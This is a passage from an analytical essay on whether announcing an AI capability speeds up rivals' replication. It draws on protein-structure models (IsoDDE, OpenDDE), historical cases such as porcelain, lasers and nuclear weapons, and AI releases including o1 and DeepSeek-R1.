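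The most important disagreement was about data. Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at Takeda Pharmaceuticals, pointed out that the report followed extensive efforts to find industry partners and potentially gain access to their private protein structures. Nobody outside the company could tell how much such data had contributed. Corso, of Boltz, didn't think proprietary data was essential, because he saw plenty of room for improvement with public data. He wanted to match the new baseline and then surpass it.

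Del Alamo and Corso read the same report but got different information about feasibility from it. If del Alamo's suspicion is right, IsoDDE shows that a company with private structures can reach this accuracy, which is discouraging for a group without any. If Corso is right, the same scores show that every group could do better with what it has.

Some people also tried to learn from what the announcement left out. *Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not*, from the researcher's newsletter AI4Science, noted that Isomorphic had reported results for proteins and ligands but none for DNA or RNA, which AlphaFold 3 also handles. The author wondered whether Isomorphic had found that including nucleic acids made the other predictions worse, had not finished adjusting the model, or had moved away from AlphaFold 3's diffusion method. Each guess would send a rival in a different direction, and the author admitted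 that people could only speculate. The newsletter's main complaint was that third parties couldn't verify the claims, and that other companies might now feel freer to release results without a model.

The day after the announcement, Deep Origin (2026), a competing drug-discovery company in California, denied that IsoDDE was the first existence proof and congratulated Isomorphic on "catching up". It said it had shown comparable results on the same Runs N' Poses test at a conference in Copenhagen the previous August, using a program that combines machine learning with a physical model of atoms. The claim comes from the company's own press release, which gives no score for that test. If the claim is accurate, Deep Origin publicly demonstrated the ligand result six months before IsoDDE, with a different method. AlQuraishi's reaction in February suggests that he either hadn't heard about the earlier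 presentation or wasn't convinced by it.

### The open models that followed

Open models were already improving when Isomorphic announced IsoDDE. ByteDance had released Protenix-v1 five days earlier, on 5 February, so the announcement can't have influenced it. Anyone could now use Protenix-v1 as a starting point. The accompanying paper probably reached readers later, since the model's entry on PyPI, a repository of Python software, links to a version of the paper dated 22 February.

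ByteDance followed with Protenix-v2 in April and Biohub with ESMFold2 in May. The language model behind ESMFold2 has six billion parameters, so Biohub had probably settled on its approach well before February. Tamarind Bio, a company that runs such models for paying customers, reported in its post *ESMFold2 and ESM-C* that ESMFold2 correctly predicted 55 per cent of the antibody–antigen complexes in FoldBench, a public test of many kinds of complex.

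OpenDDE was online by 4 July, 144 days after the IsoDDE announcement. Its full name, Open Drug Discovery Engine, closely resembles Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine, and the OpenDDE Project complains in the introduction to *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* that the most capable system remains closed. Isomorphic's announcement clearly influenced how the project described its aim, but the extent of its influence on the decision to build a model is less clear.

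The OpenDDE Project started from published work, including Protenix-v1 and the latest OpenFold. It made the central part of the network three times as wide as AlphaFold 3's, so that part needed about nine times as much computation to run. It added a stage where the model works with pieces of each amino acid, such as the backbone and the side chain, before placing individual atoms. During training, it also rewarded predictions in which the surfaces of two molecules fitted together without gaps or collisions. None of these choices came from Isomorphic's report, which didn't describe IsoDDE's architecture.

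Training took six weeks on 400 GPUs and another week on 64 newer ones, or about 414,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of two dollars per GPU-hour, that would cost about $830,000. Preparing the data took another five weeks, for a total of 12 weeks, which would fit into the 144 days with two months to spare. From its first stage, training used predicted complexes that other researchers described in March 2026, so the main training run almost certainly began after the IsoDDE announcement, although planning may have begun before it.

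The OpenDDE Project reports these results for antibody–antigen complexes, counting a prediction as successful if it is at least acceptable by DockQ:

- On PXMeter-AB, the model succeeded in 51.0 per cent of cases.
- On the antibody part of FoldBench, it succeeded in 70.0 per cent.
- On 2026ARK-AB, a set of 164 recent structures that the project assembled itself, it succeeded in 66.4 per cent. ESMFold2, the next best model in the comparison, managed 51.0 per cent.

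The charts behind these results compare OpenDDE with Protenix-v1 but omit IsoDDE and the newer Protenix-v2. IsoDDE appears in a separate figure, which plots the antibody accuracy of several models against the amount of computing used to train them. Accuracy rises with computing, quickly at first and then more slowly. None of the plotted models reaches IsoDDE's score, which is shown as a reference level, though OpenDDE comes closest.

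The OpenDDE abstract's claim of IsoDDE-level accuracy is too strong. In the limitations section, the project says that OpenDDE reaches IsoDDE's reported accuracy on several benchmarks, but that it knows too little about IsoDDE to explain any differences. Co-folding includes protein–ligand complexes, but the project says it doesn't claim to have optimised the model for placing ligands, screening possible drugs or ranking them by affinity.

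### Independent tests

Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* begins with the author's doubts, because many companies had claimed their models beat AlphaFold 3 and a good number of those models had done worse when others tested them. Tamarind ran OpenDDE, Protenix-v2 and ESMFold2 on two sets of tests and found that all three improved on AlphaFold 3's published antibody results. Tamarind sells access to these models and so benefits when they look good, but its check didn't depend on the developers' own runs.

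Jang, Kim and Ahn (2026) made a more careful comparison in *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations*. They gave AlphaFold 3, Protenix-v1, ESMFold2 and OpenDDE the same proteins and the same alignments of related sequences, generated 25 predictions from each model for every case, and scored the one to which the model assigned the highest confidence. They also developed a way to combine the models, and the last row of the table shows its best result on each test.

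| Model | Antibodies, FoldBench | Antibodies, ARK | Ligands, FoldBench | Ligands, hardest part of Runs N' Poses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 52.4% | 47.7% | 61.2% | 28.9% |
| Protenix-v1 | 47.6% | 45.9% | 62.7% | 21.1% |
| ESMFold2 | 52.4% | 48.7% | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| OpenDDE | 59.4% | 58.9% | 55.3% | 15.6% |
| Best combination | 68.2% | 64.4% | 67.7% | 28.9% |

OpenDDE is the best single model for antibodies in both tests, which confirms its developers' main claim, but its lead is smaller than they reported. Tamarind Bio's *Use OpenDDE Online*, which summarises the developers' figures, gives 70.0 per cent for OpenDDE on the FoldBench antibodies and 48.8 per cent for AlphaFold 3, a difference of 21 points. In the tests by Jang and colleagues, the difference is 7 points, or 12 complexes out of 170. Tamarind also mentions a general version of OpenDDE and another for antibodies, so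 the developers and Jang's team may have tested different versions.

Jang and colleagues found that OpenDDE produced 1.2 times as many high-quality predictions as AlphaFold 3 on FoldBench and 1.5 times as many on ARK. Isomorphic claimed 2.3 times as many for IsoDDE. The comparison is rough because the three ratios come from different sets of antibodies and different numbers of attempts per case, so they can't establish which model is better. But they are more consistent with the remaining gap in OpenDDE's own figure than with its abstract.

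Open release also let Jang and colleagues combine the four models without retraining any of them. They trained small networks to translate one model's internal representation of a complex into another's, averaged the results, and had one model generate the structure. When OpenDDE generated the structure, accuracy on the FoldBench antibodies rose from 59.4 to 68.2 per cent. The method required running all four models and extracting their internal representations, which Isomorphic's published scores wouldn't have allowed.

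Accurate structures are also only part of what an antibody designer needs. In *Revisiting Structure-Based Filtering for AI-Designed Antibodies*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether predictions from AlphaFold 3, Protenix-v2, ESMFold2 and OpenDDE could identify the antibodies that bind, using 4,184 antibody–antigen pairs with laboratory results. The predictions gave substantial but incomplete information about binding. For ranking candidates against the same antigen, the model's confidence in the parts of the antibody away from the binding loops was more useful than its confidence in the contact between antibody and antigen. A team could therefore match IsoDDE's structural accuracy and still be some way from matching its value to a drug company.

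### Published scores as targets

A published score shows that a result is possible and gives rivals a number to beat, on a measure the leading developer thinks is worth reporting. A manager can use it to set a team's goal, and the team can use it to justify another few hundred thousand GPU-hours to a funder.

IsoDDE's score can even help with planning. A developer can extend the curve in OpenDDE's figure to estimate how much more computing it would take to reach IsoDDE's level. The OpenDDE Project does something similar when it concludes that further scaling may continue to help, with diminishing returns. The estimate holds only if the curve continues and the developer's approach can become at least as accurate as Isomorphic's. Without IsoDDE's score, the project could still have drawn the curve, but it would have had less reason to believe that accuracy could rise that much further.

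The same paper shows where some of the improvement might come from. OpenDDE produced at least one successful prediction for about 66 per cent of FoldBench antibodies when given one random starting point for each, and for more than 90 per cent when given hundreds. But it often ranked other predictions above its best one, and the share of cases in which its top-ranked prediction was of high quality rose only from about 28 to 34 per cent. A team with such a model can already generate many successful predictions and needs a better way to choose among them. The team could have learned this from its own experiments, without Isomorphic's announcement.

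Scores from a closed model are an awkward target because nobody else can measure them again. Even for ESMFold2, which anybody can download, reported scores on the FoldBench antibodies differ. Tamarind's launch post gives 55 per cent, the OpenDDE Project 58 and Jang and colleagues 52. The number of attempts, the supporting data and the exact list of complexes can all affect the result. A claim to have matched IsoDDE to within a few points therefore means little, because IsoDDE's score might have changed by as much under another team's procedure.

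Isomorphic could settle the question by running IsoDDE on the same tests as its competitors, but it has no obvious reason to. A close result would weaken its claim to be ahead, and a large lead would show the developers of the open models how much they still had to improve.

A team may also improve the result it is aiming at and neglect others. OpenDDE is the strongest of the four models on antibodies and the weakest on ligands. The project chose to concentrate on proteins, and in early analyses it saw little connection between accuracy on protein–protein contacts and accuracy in placing ligands. This specialisation may be sensible, but the antibody scores alone would mislead a reader about how much of IsoDDE the project had replicated.

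### The missing match on ligands

The ligand result impressed AlQuraishi most, and open models have made the least progress towards matching it. In tests by Jang and colleagues, OpenDDE correctly placed 14 of 90 ligands in the hardest category of Runs N' Poses, while AlphaFold 3 placed 26. Even the best combination of the four models only equalled AlphaFold 3. Doing twice as well as AlphaFold 3 would mean placing about 52. Isomorphic's test conditions may have been different, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

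Isomorphic announced the antibody and ligand results in the same report, with about the same amount of detail. If not knowing that a result was possible had been the main obstacle, the open models should have made progress on both. By September they had made substantial progress on antibodies but almost none on the hardest ligands. That is some evidence that the main obstacle with ligands was something else, perhaps private data or an idea Isomorphic has not disclosed.

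The comparison is imperfect because the OpenDDE Project wasn't trying to match the ligand result. Jang and colleagues also tested only four models, including the first version of Protenix, so a better open model for ligands may exist. Deep Origin says it had matched the result before Isomorphic announced it, and it planned to release its program publicly in the first half of 2026. An independent test of that program would be particularly informative because the program uses a different method.

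Affinity predictions are even harder to judge. Pandit, Koodli and colleagues (2026), in *STORM*, note that IsoDDE has the highest reported scores on several affinity tests, but they compare their own model with Boltz-2 instead. Isomorphic gives a cut-off date for its training data but doesn't say what the data were, so a higher score might only mean that IsoDDE was trained on more or better measurements.

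STORM does not use the three-dimensional structure. It uses about 1.7 million published measurements to learn how similar molecules tend to bind, then applies those patterns to new pairs of molecules and proteins. It matched or exceeded Boltz-2 on several tests and was more than 100,000 times as fast.

Boltz-2's developers published their method and weights in 2025. Pandit and colleagues list other teams that have since adopted Boltz-2's basic design, in which a co-folding model supplies the structure and a second module predicts the affinity. One of them, SandboxAQ, added an affinity module to OpenFold. IsoDDE's affinity scores are better than Boltz-2's, but a team that wants to build on IsoDDE has only those scores to work from.

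## What an existence proof does not supply

A team that has only IsoDDE's scores is in much the same position as European potters before the eighteenth century, who could buy Chinese porcelain and knew what people would pay for it but couldn't make it. Sceptics about existence proofs think most replication is like this, because rivals usually know that a thing can be done but lack the materials, equipment and skill to do it.

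Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what a country needs to build nuclear weapons "in addition to the will". The list, which he calls incomplete, includes enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists, chemists, processing plants, money, a test site and institutions that can run a large construction project. Hiroshima strengthened Stalin's will to build a bomb and released the money for it, but the Soviet Union still had to find the uranium.

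### Porcelain

In 1940 the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber coined the term "stimulus diffusion" for cases where an idea spreads from one culture to another without the technique for carrying it out. *Technological Transfer and Innovation in Ancient Eurasia* (Potts, 2012) describes his example of porcelain. Chinese exports gave Europeans a reason to make porcelain more cheaply at home, but they had to find suitable clays and design the kilns themselves. Kroeber regarded European porcelain as an invention, though one that "was not really independent".

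Marco Polo described porcelain at the end of the thirteenth century, but Europeans did not make the hard Chinese kind until around 1708, in Saxony. For about four centuries they had proof that porcelain was possible and, increasingly, samples to study. An existence proof can be of little use to people who lack the method, even for centuries.

The four-century replication lag doesn't show how much the Chinese example helped, however. Europeans took the goal from Chinese porcelain but still had to invent the method. Without the example, European potters might have taken far longer to think of making such a material, or never have tried. The acceleration is S − A, the time between 1708 and the date when Europeans would have made porcelain if they had never seen any. Nobody knows that date, but it could be centuries after 1708, so a long lag is compatible with a large acceleration.

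Historians of early metalworking disagree about how much a bare hint helps. One map that Potts discusses shows six regions where metallurgy supposedly began independently, with China the last. The metallurgist Cyril Stanley Smith couldn't believe the basic ideas were so easy to discover. He thought travellers might have carried a garbled suggestion to China, even though the Chinese then developed their own furnaces, moulds and casting methods. Donald Wagner replied that anyone who believes this happened must produce positive evidence for it. His objection also applies to many claims about existence proofs, because a rival who takes only an idea may leave no evidence of it.

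### What laser builders couldn't learn from papers

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice or contact and that documents don't capture. Most people who can ride a bicycle couldn't write instructions that would teach someone else to. The sociologist Harry Collins looked for tacit knowledge in physics. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces the spread of a new gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, where earlier ones had needed much lower pressures.

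A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, first ran the laser early in 1968 and kept it secret for two years. Its builders had gone ahead despite being told that the principle couldn't possibly work, so the announcement in January 1970 was an existence proof. Most British scientists learned of it from a short note in *New Scientist*. By the summer of 1971 Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built such a laser or were trying to.

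Nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded by using written sources alone, though several had tried. Origin published a paper in June 1970, but one of its members told Collins that an article is "always enough to show that you've done it" and never enough to let anyone else do it. By that description, even a scientific paper can prove that something is possible without fully explaining how to do it.

The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had taken on somebody from it. Even then they often failed at first, because the laboratories they copied didn't know which features mattered. Collins describes a typical mistake in Physics Today's *Q&A*. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold a heavy capacitor close to the top electrode. People working from a circuit diagram, which was correct but didn't show how long the connecting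 lead should be, naturally put the capacitor on the bench. That made the lead too long, giving it too much inductance (a tendency to resist changes in current), and the laser didn't work.

Laser builders also needed to know what they could ignore. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, got the impression that it had to follow them very precisely, and found the machining impossible. Another British group filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American one used aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

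Collins found most of his laboratories by asking each one to name others, a method that could easily miss a group working alone. So he also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, checked grant applications and searched for papers that cited Origin's work. He found no isolated builders, though he acknowledged that somebody could reinvent the laser without reading about it. Two laboratories, one British and one French, were at most six months behind Origin on the more advanced of its two designs, even though Origin's simpler design hadn't occurred to them.

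The study shows that the announcement was insufficient by itself, but it still helped Origin's rivals to start. Many laboratories were already trying to raise the pressure of their lasers, and they now knew that somebody had managed it and whom to visit. The announcement also slowed Origin's own work. One of the inventors calculated that he travelled 86,000 miles in the following year, and he said the demand for his appearances had halted his development programme for a full year. A company that refuses visitors avoids most of that delay, though rivals still learn whose staff they might try to hire.

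A precise published result can go unmatched for much longer. Russian physicists measured an exceptionally high quality factor in sapphire, meaning that a crystal keeps vibrating for a long time after it is set in motion. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) reports that Western laboratories needed about 20 years to repeat the measurement. The Russian techniques included hanging the crystal from a Chinese silk thread greased with pig fat. A Glasgow group succeeded only after its members visited Moscow and a Russian scientist came to Glasgow. Missing skill explains at least some of the delay. Trust mattered too, since a laboratory that can't repeat a surprising measurement has to decide whether the mistake is its own or the original team's.

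### Whether anyone could uninvent the bomb

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi apply Collins's idea to nuclear weapons. They argue that if design stopped and the designers died without training successors, the weapons would in an important sense be uninvented. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie suggests that two generations might be long enough for this to happen. Textbooks and archives would survive, but building a bomb would be closer to reinventing it than to copying it. People would still have an existence proof and a great deal of route information, so the difficulty of building a bomb would show how much those two things leave out.

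The idea of the bomb was essentially in place by early 1943, but the founders of Los Alamos badly underestimated the work needed to build one. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director, had written that three experienced men and perhaps three younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including five secretaries, but the staff grew to several thousand. This is good evidence that the idea is a small part of building a bomb. It is weaker evidence about tacit knowledge, because the staff could write down much of what they worked out, as Fuchs did for Moscow.

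MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of the American weapons laboratories. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* reports that designers insisted computer programs of up to a million lines hadn't removed the need for human judgement. They put the number of fully experienced designers in the United States at no more than a few dozen. Experts may overrate skills that only they have, but these designers had watched their predictions succeed or fail in nuclear tests, so their opinion deserves some weight.

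The spread of the bomb is harder to interpret. The Soviets took slightly longer to build their copy than the Americans took to build the original, despite having Fuchs's description, but they also had to wait for plutonium. Britain had several scientists who had worked on the American bomb, but its project still took longer than the American one and produced a noticeably different design. A few experienced people evidently couldn't bring home everything that a staff of thousands had known, though shortages of money and material must also have contributed. Iraq bought much of its equipment and then needed time to learn how to operate it.

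MacKenzie concedes that later programmes learn from earlier ones how hard the task is, that some of the necessary skills can come from civil nuclear power or other military work, and that there may be simpler routes to a crude working device. The first concession allows an existence proof to have some effect. A government that started again after two generations would know that the job could be done and roughly what it had cost, whereas Oppenheimer was guessing. That knowledge would help the government plan, but might also put it off. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment avoided most of these difficulties because they had to produce only a design, not a bomb.

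*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of permanently dismantling a weapons programme, alongside the loss of its materials and institutions. That seems right, because a country that has forgotten how to make a bomb but kept its enrichment plants is much closer to having one than a country that remembers how but has lost its plants.

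### What imitators pay

*Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) estimated how much firms save by coming second, using 48 new products from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitating a product cost about 65 per cent as much as developing the original and took about 70 per cent as long. Patents account for little of the imitation cost in electronics, where they added only about 7 per cent.

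These imitators could buy the product, measure it and take it apart, and they could often read a patent as well. The 30 per cent saving in time therefore reflects both knowing that the product works and what the imitator learned by examining it. A rival that has only an announcement should expect to save less time once it begins work. Wiener's fifty per cent would be a bigger saving than the average firm made with a finished product to examine.

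But the imitation figures also leave out the effect an existence proof can have on whether a firm starts at all. Mansfield and colleagues counted an imitator's time from the start of its own work on the product, so a firm that would never have started without the innovator's success counts the same as one that would have started anyway. The figures are useful for estimating how long a determined rival will take, but they provide almost no information about how many rivals an announcement will create.

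### What stays scarce for an AI developer

A competitor's announcement may make it easier for the managers of an AI laboratory to raise money and interest their staff in the problem. This helps most when money can quickly buy what the laboratory lacks.

Money can usually buy computing, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone announces a result. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, note that training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They cite estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and that the amount needed to train an image classifier to a given accuracy has halved every nine months. At those rates, the cost of reaching a given accuracy would fall by about 72 per cent a year. A laboratory that could afford only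 a tenth of the computing it needed could afford all of it in about 22 months on the same budget.

Pilz and colleagues expect large investors to stay ahead even as older capabilities spread, because the leader also benefits from cheaper computing and can use it to build something better. They expect followers to catch up mainly where more computing hardly makes a model more useful. Protein models may be closer to that point than language models are, since predictions more accurate than the experiments that check them would be hard to recognise as better. Protein models also need less computing. Training AlphaFold took about a thousandth as much as training GPT-3, a language model of the same year.

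Data can be much harder to get. Every developer can use the public archive of protein structures, but drug companies decide who can use the structures in their own files. If del Alamo is right that private structures may have contributed to IsoDDE, open developers may be missing an ingredient, as European potters were without suitable clay. A well-funded rival could license similar data or pay laboratories to produce them, but experiments take time, and the rival can't tell from an announcement without details which data to buy.

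Developers who publish a method can still leave out settings, such as how fast the model should adjust at each stage of training or how often to train it on each type of molecule. If a rival has to guess ten settings and has three plausible values for each, there are 59,049 combinations. It could make one baseline run and then change each setting in turn, which takes only 21 runs, but it would miss values that work well only in combination. It would probably test small models to save money, and the best settings for those may not suit a large one. A rival trying to reproduce IsoDDE has a worse problem, because it doesn't know the model's design either.

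Skilled staff also remain scarce. Pilz and colleagues point out that a large training run is a difficult engineering task, so buying computing power doesn't guarantee a good model. Leading companies also employ many of the best researchers, who may make improvements in hardware or algorithms that the companies keep to themselves.

### Why software may spread faster

Someone who thinks existence proofs matter more in AI can reply that software leaves less room for tacit knowledge than lasers or bombs do. A circuit diagram can omit the length of a wire, but a training program needs a value for every setting before it will run. Once its developers publish the program, anybody can copy every value, including those whose importance nobody has noticed. Collins heard of a British group that had built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser and given up when it failed. Developers who copy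 a program may still have trouble with different hardware or missing data, but they can be sure the copy is exact.

Recent protein models provide some evidence for this. The OpenDDE Project needed only about 12 weeks to prepare its data and train its model, and it didn't have to visit other developers to get a working model to start from.

Open code also saves rivals from solving the same problem separately. The British university laboratories in Collins's study competed and shared little. When he told them who else was building the laser, they arranged no new contacts. He estimated that the laboratory that couldn't machine its electrodes lost perhaps six months and £2,000 because it didn't collaborate. A protein-modelling group with a similar difficulty can often look up how another group dealt with it.

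People can probably move more freely too. Governments try to keep weapons designers from moving between national programmes, whereas an AI researcher can usually join a competitor. Staff moves could matter a lot, since four of the twelve main transfers of knowledge in Collins's study involved somebody moving for a long period. For protein models, the evidence is much better for code than for staff, because developers normally say which programs they built on but don't publish what they learned from new colleagues.

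But copying code doesn't remove the need for judgement. The American weapons designers had their programs and still thought they needed experience to use them well. A team that copies a training program gets the settings that worked but not the failed experiments behind them, so it may not know what to change when it wants a better model.

Open code can also spread only the ideas that someone has put into it. If IsoDDE's unmatched ligand result depends on an idea Isomorphic has kept private, an open group will have to discover that idea independently. Once one group does and publishes its code, the others can copy it, so Isomorphic's lead on ligands could last for years and then disappear within weeks.

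## Separating the effect of an announcement from parallel progress

A rival that matches a capability soon after its announcement may look like an imitator even if it was already close behind. In June 1858 Charles Darwin received a manuscript in which Alfred Russel Wallace, a naturalist working in the Malay Archipelago, set out the theory of natural selection. About two weeks later, Darwin's friends presented both men's accounts of the theory to a scientific society in London. Darwin had written a long essay on the theory in 1844 and held it back, so he had not copied Wallace. Wallace's manuscript prompted Darwin to publish a discovery he had already made.

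The sociologist Robert Merton called such cases multiple discoveries, meaning that two or more people reach the same result independently. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), he argued that multiples are the normal pattern in science and that singletons, discoveries with only one discoverer, need explaining. He and Elinor Barber examined 264 multiples, of which 179 had two discoverers and the rest had more. Merton thought many apparent singletons would have been multiples too, because scientists often abandon work when they learn that someone else has published it. An announcement can therefore destroy the evidence that others were about to succeed. But his argument is hard to refute, because anyone can claim that a singleton would have been a multiple if others had not stopped work.

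### The lag there would have been in silence

The replication lag (A) is the time from the first announcement of a capability to a rival's demonstration of a comparable one. The counterfactual lag (S) is the time the rival would have taken, counting from the same day, if the developer had said nothing. The effect of the announcement is the acceleration, S − A.

Short lags are common in a crowded field even when the laboratories learn nothing from each other. Suppose five laboratories work on the same problem in complete secrecy, each with the same constant chance of success per month, so that each would take two years on average. On average, the first success comes after about five months and the second six months later. Half the time, the gap between them is less than about four months. An observer who saw only the two dates could easily conclude that the first success had prompted the second.

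A very short lag can be evidence against a large acceleration. If a rival was still working when an announcement came and finished 16 days later, the remaining work would have had to go about 24 times faster for the news to have saved a year. A longer lag leaves more room for an effect, as it did with porcelain, but also more time for other causes to act.

The falling price of training is one cause of replication apart from announcements. Pilz and colleagues report that GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing in 2020, and that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

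### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, in which Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and other organisations would use a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to help secure critical software. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners because it thought the software industry needed time to prepare for the model's skill at finding security flaws, as Willison (2026) explained the same day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to its paying subscribers on 23 April, 16 days later.

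The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested both models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10. Ten attempts per model are too few to show a difference in capability on this test alone. If the models were equally capable, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37 per cent of the time.

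OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.5 in response to Glasswing. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* summarises a report of 24 March that OpenAI had finished pretraining a model codenamed "Spud". Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of making a language model, and Altman told employees that he expected a very strong model in "a few weeks". Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) gives Spud as GPT-5.5's codename, though some observers had doubted that OpenAI could release the same model only a month later. Goldman's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* (2026) adds that the Bank of New York had been testing GPT-5.5 "in recent weeks".

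OpenAI had also expected a model with this kind of skill. It introduced safeguards against cyber misuse with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) says outside experts had been working on them for months. 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) reports Altman's statement that OpenAI was finding "similar results to Anthropic". That statement is weaker evidence, because the head of a rival company would want people to believe it whether or not it was true.

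Glasswing may have affected when OpenAI released the model or how it described it, as Wallace's manuscript affected Darwin. But OpenAI's release schedule is enough to explain the dates. GPT-5.5 came six weeks after GPT-5.4, and a company that releases a model every six weeks will, on average, release one within three weeks of any announcement.

The lag also depends on what counts as matching Mythos Preview. The newer version completed AISI's second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into an index. By that measure, an early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5, but the version that Glasswing's partners received in April was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, compared with about three months for GPT-5.5.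 The lag is 16 days if the threshold is completing The Last Ones, but GPT-5.5 hadn't matched the April version's full ability.

Epoch's figures also give a rough estimate of the counterfactual lag for that higher threshold. The trend would reach the April version's level in early November 2026. If OpenAI stayed three months ahead of the trend, it would reach that level in early August, four months after the announcement, even if the announcement had no effect. Only an earlier arrival would suggest acceleration. But Epoch's 90 per cent interval runs from 3 to 13 months ahead of the trend for Mythos Preview and from 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5, so the counterfactual lag could be anything from almost nothing to about a year.

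### Gold at the mathematics olympiad

Two AI companies reached the same result at almost the same time at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. On 19 July, three days after the contestants finished their second paper, OpenAI said an unreleased model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same score for a version of its Gemini model, which it must have had before it heard OpenAI's news.

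The order of the announcements doesn't show who succeeded first. Demis Hassabis said DeepMind had delayed its announcement because the organisers wanted AI companies to let the students celebrate first. The contest also gives the companies a common deadline, so their results arrive close together whether or not the companies influence each other. Neither company had much doubt left that gold was possible, because in July 2024 DeepMind had announced a system that scored 28 points, one short of gold.

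DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, released DeepSeekMath-V2 on 27 November 2025, 131 days after OpenAI's announcement. DeepSeek also claimed that its model had solved five of the six problems, although the solutions were online by then. It had trained one model to find faults in proofs and used that model's judgements to reward another for writing better ones. The accompanying paper gives a technical reason for this method: a model can learn to produce correct final answers by faulty reasoning, but a proof is worthless if its reasoning is wrong. DeepSeek had been publishing work on mathematical models since February 2024, so its interest in the subject predated the July results.

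Within days of the contest, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang posted a paper reporting that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model already available to the public, could solve five of the problems when a program made it repeatedly check and revise its answers. They gave it a general hint on two of the problems, which made their task slightly easier than the companies'. Still, people outside the leading laboratories could get close to gold with a public model, so DeepSeek would probably have reached the same level soon without the July announcements. The announcements may have given it a clearer target, but there is no good evidence that they saved it much time.

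### What DeepSeek took from o1

The announcement of OpenAI's o1 is more likely to have accelerated replication, because it surprised more people. OpenAI released a preview on 12 September 2024. The model worked through a problem in a long passage of text before answering. It scored 74 per cent on a demanding American school mathematics test, compared with 12 per cent for its predecessor. OpenAI hid the full text from users and showed them a summary, partly to keep a competitive advantage.

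The announcement still revealed part of the method. OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. It published a few complete examples of the model's reasoning, and charts showing that accuracy rose both with more of this training and with more time spent on each problem. Without knowing the training procedure, rivals still knew that a great deal of reinforcement learning could teach a language model to reason at length, and that doing so was worth the expense.

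DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model on 20 November, 69 days after o1 was announced, and the full DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after the announcement. The R1 paper credits o1 with being the first to improve results by lengthening the model's reasoning, but treats how to do this well as an open question. It says no earlier attempt by other researchers had matched o1's general reasoning ability. By the paper's account, then, o1 provided a standard to reach and one broad feature of the solution.

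The same paper describes two approaches that failed for DeepSeek. One rewarded each step of an argument separately, and the other searched through a branching tree of possible steps, as programs for playing Go do. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 used one of these. DeepSeek had to find out by experiment that a simpler method, rewarding correct final answers, worked better.

DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used to train R1 in a February 2024 paper on mathematics, seven months before o1. In an interview that July, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said mathematics and code were natural testing grounds for advanced AI because, as in Go, a system can check its answers and improve by learning from itself. DeepSeek later trained R1 on these kinds of problems. Mark Chen, then a senior research executive at OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek had "independently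 found some of the core ideas" behind o1. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate a competitor's originality, though OpenAI wanted to calm the excitement about R1 at the time.

DeepSeek may have learned from OpenAI's outputs rather than from its announcement. OpenAI said at the time that it had seen signs of this. During peer review of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers said they hadn't trained the model on reasoning generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used for the base model contained some text that such models had written. If OpenAI's suspicion was right, part of the speed-up came from access to its models, which OpenAI could limit but not prevent by hiding o1's reasoning.

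Daya Guo, one of the R1 paper's main authors, wrote on X that the full-size model's reinforcement learning began only after DeepSeek released its base model in late December 2024, and took two or three weeks. That run started three months after o1, but the algorithm it used dates from seven months before o1. Most likely, DeepSeek was already heading in this direction and sped up because of o1, perhaps saving some months. DeepSeek's staff have not published enough detail to support a more precise figure.

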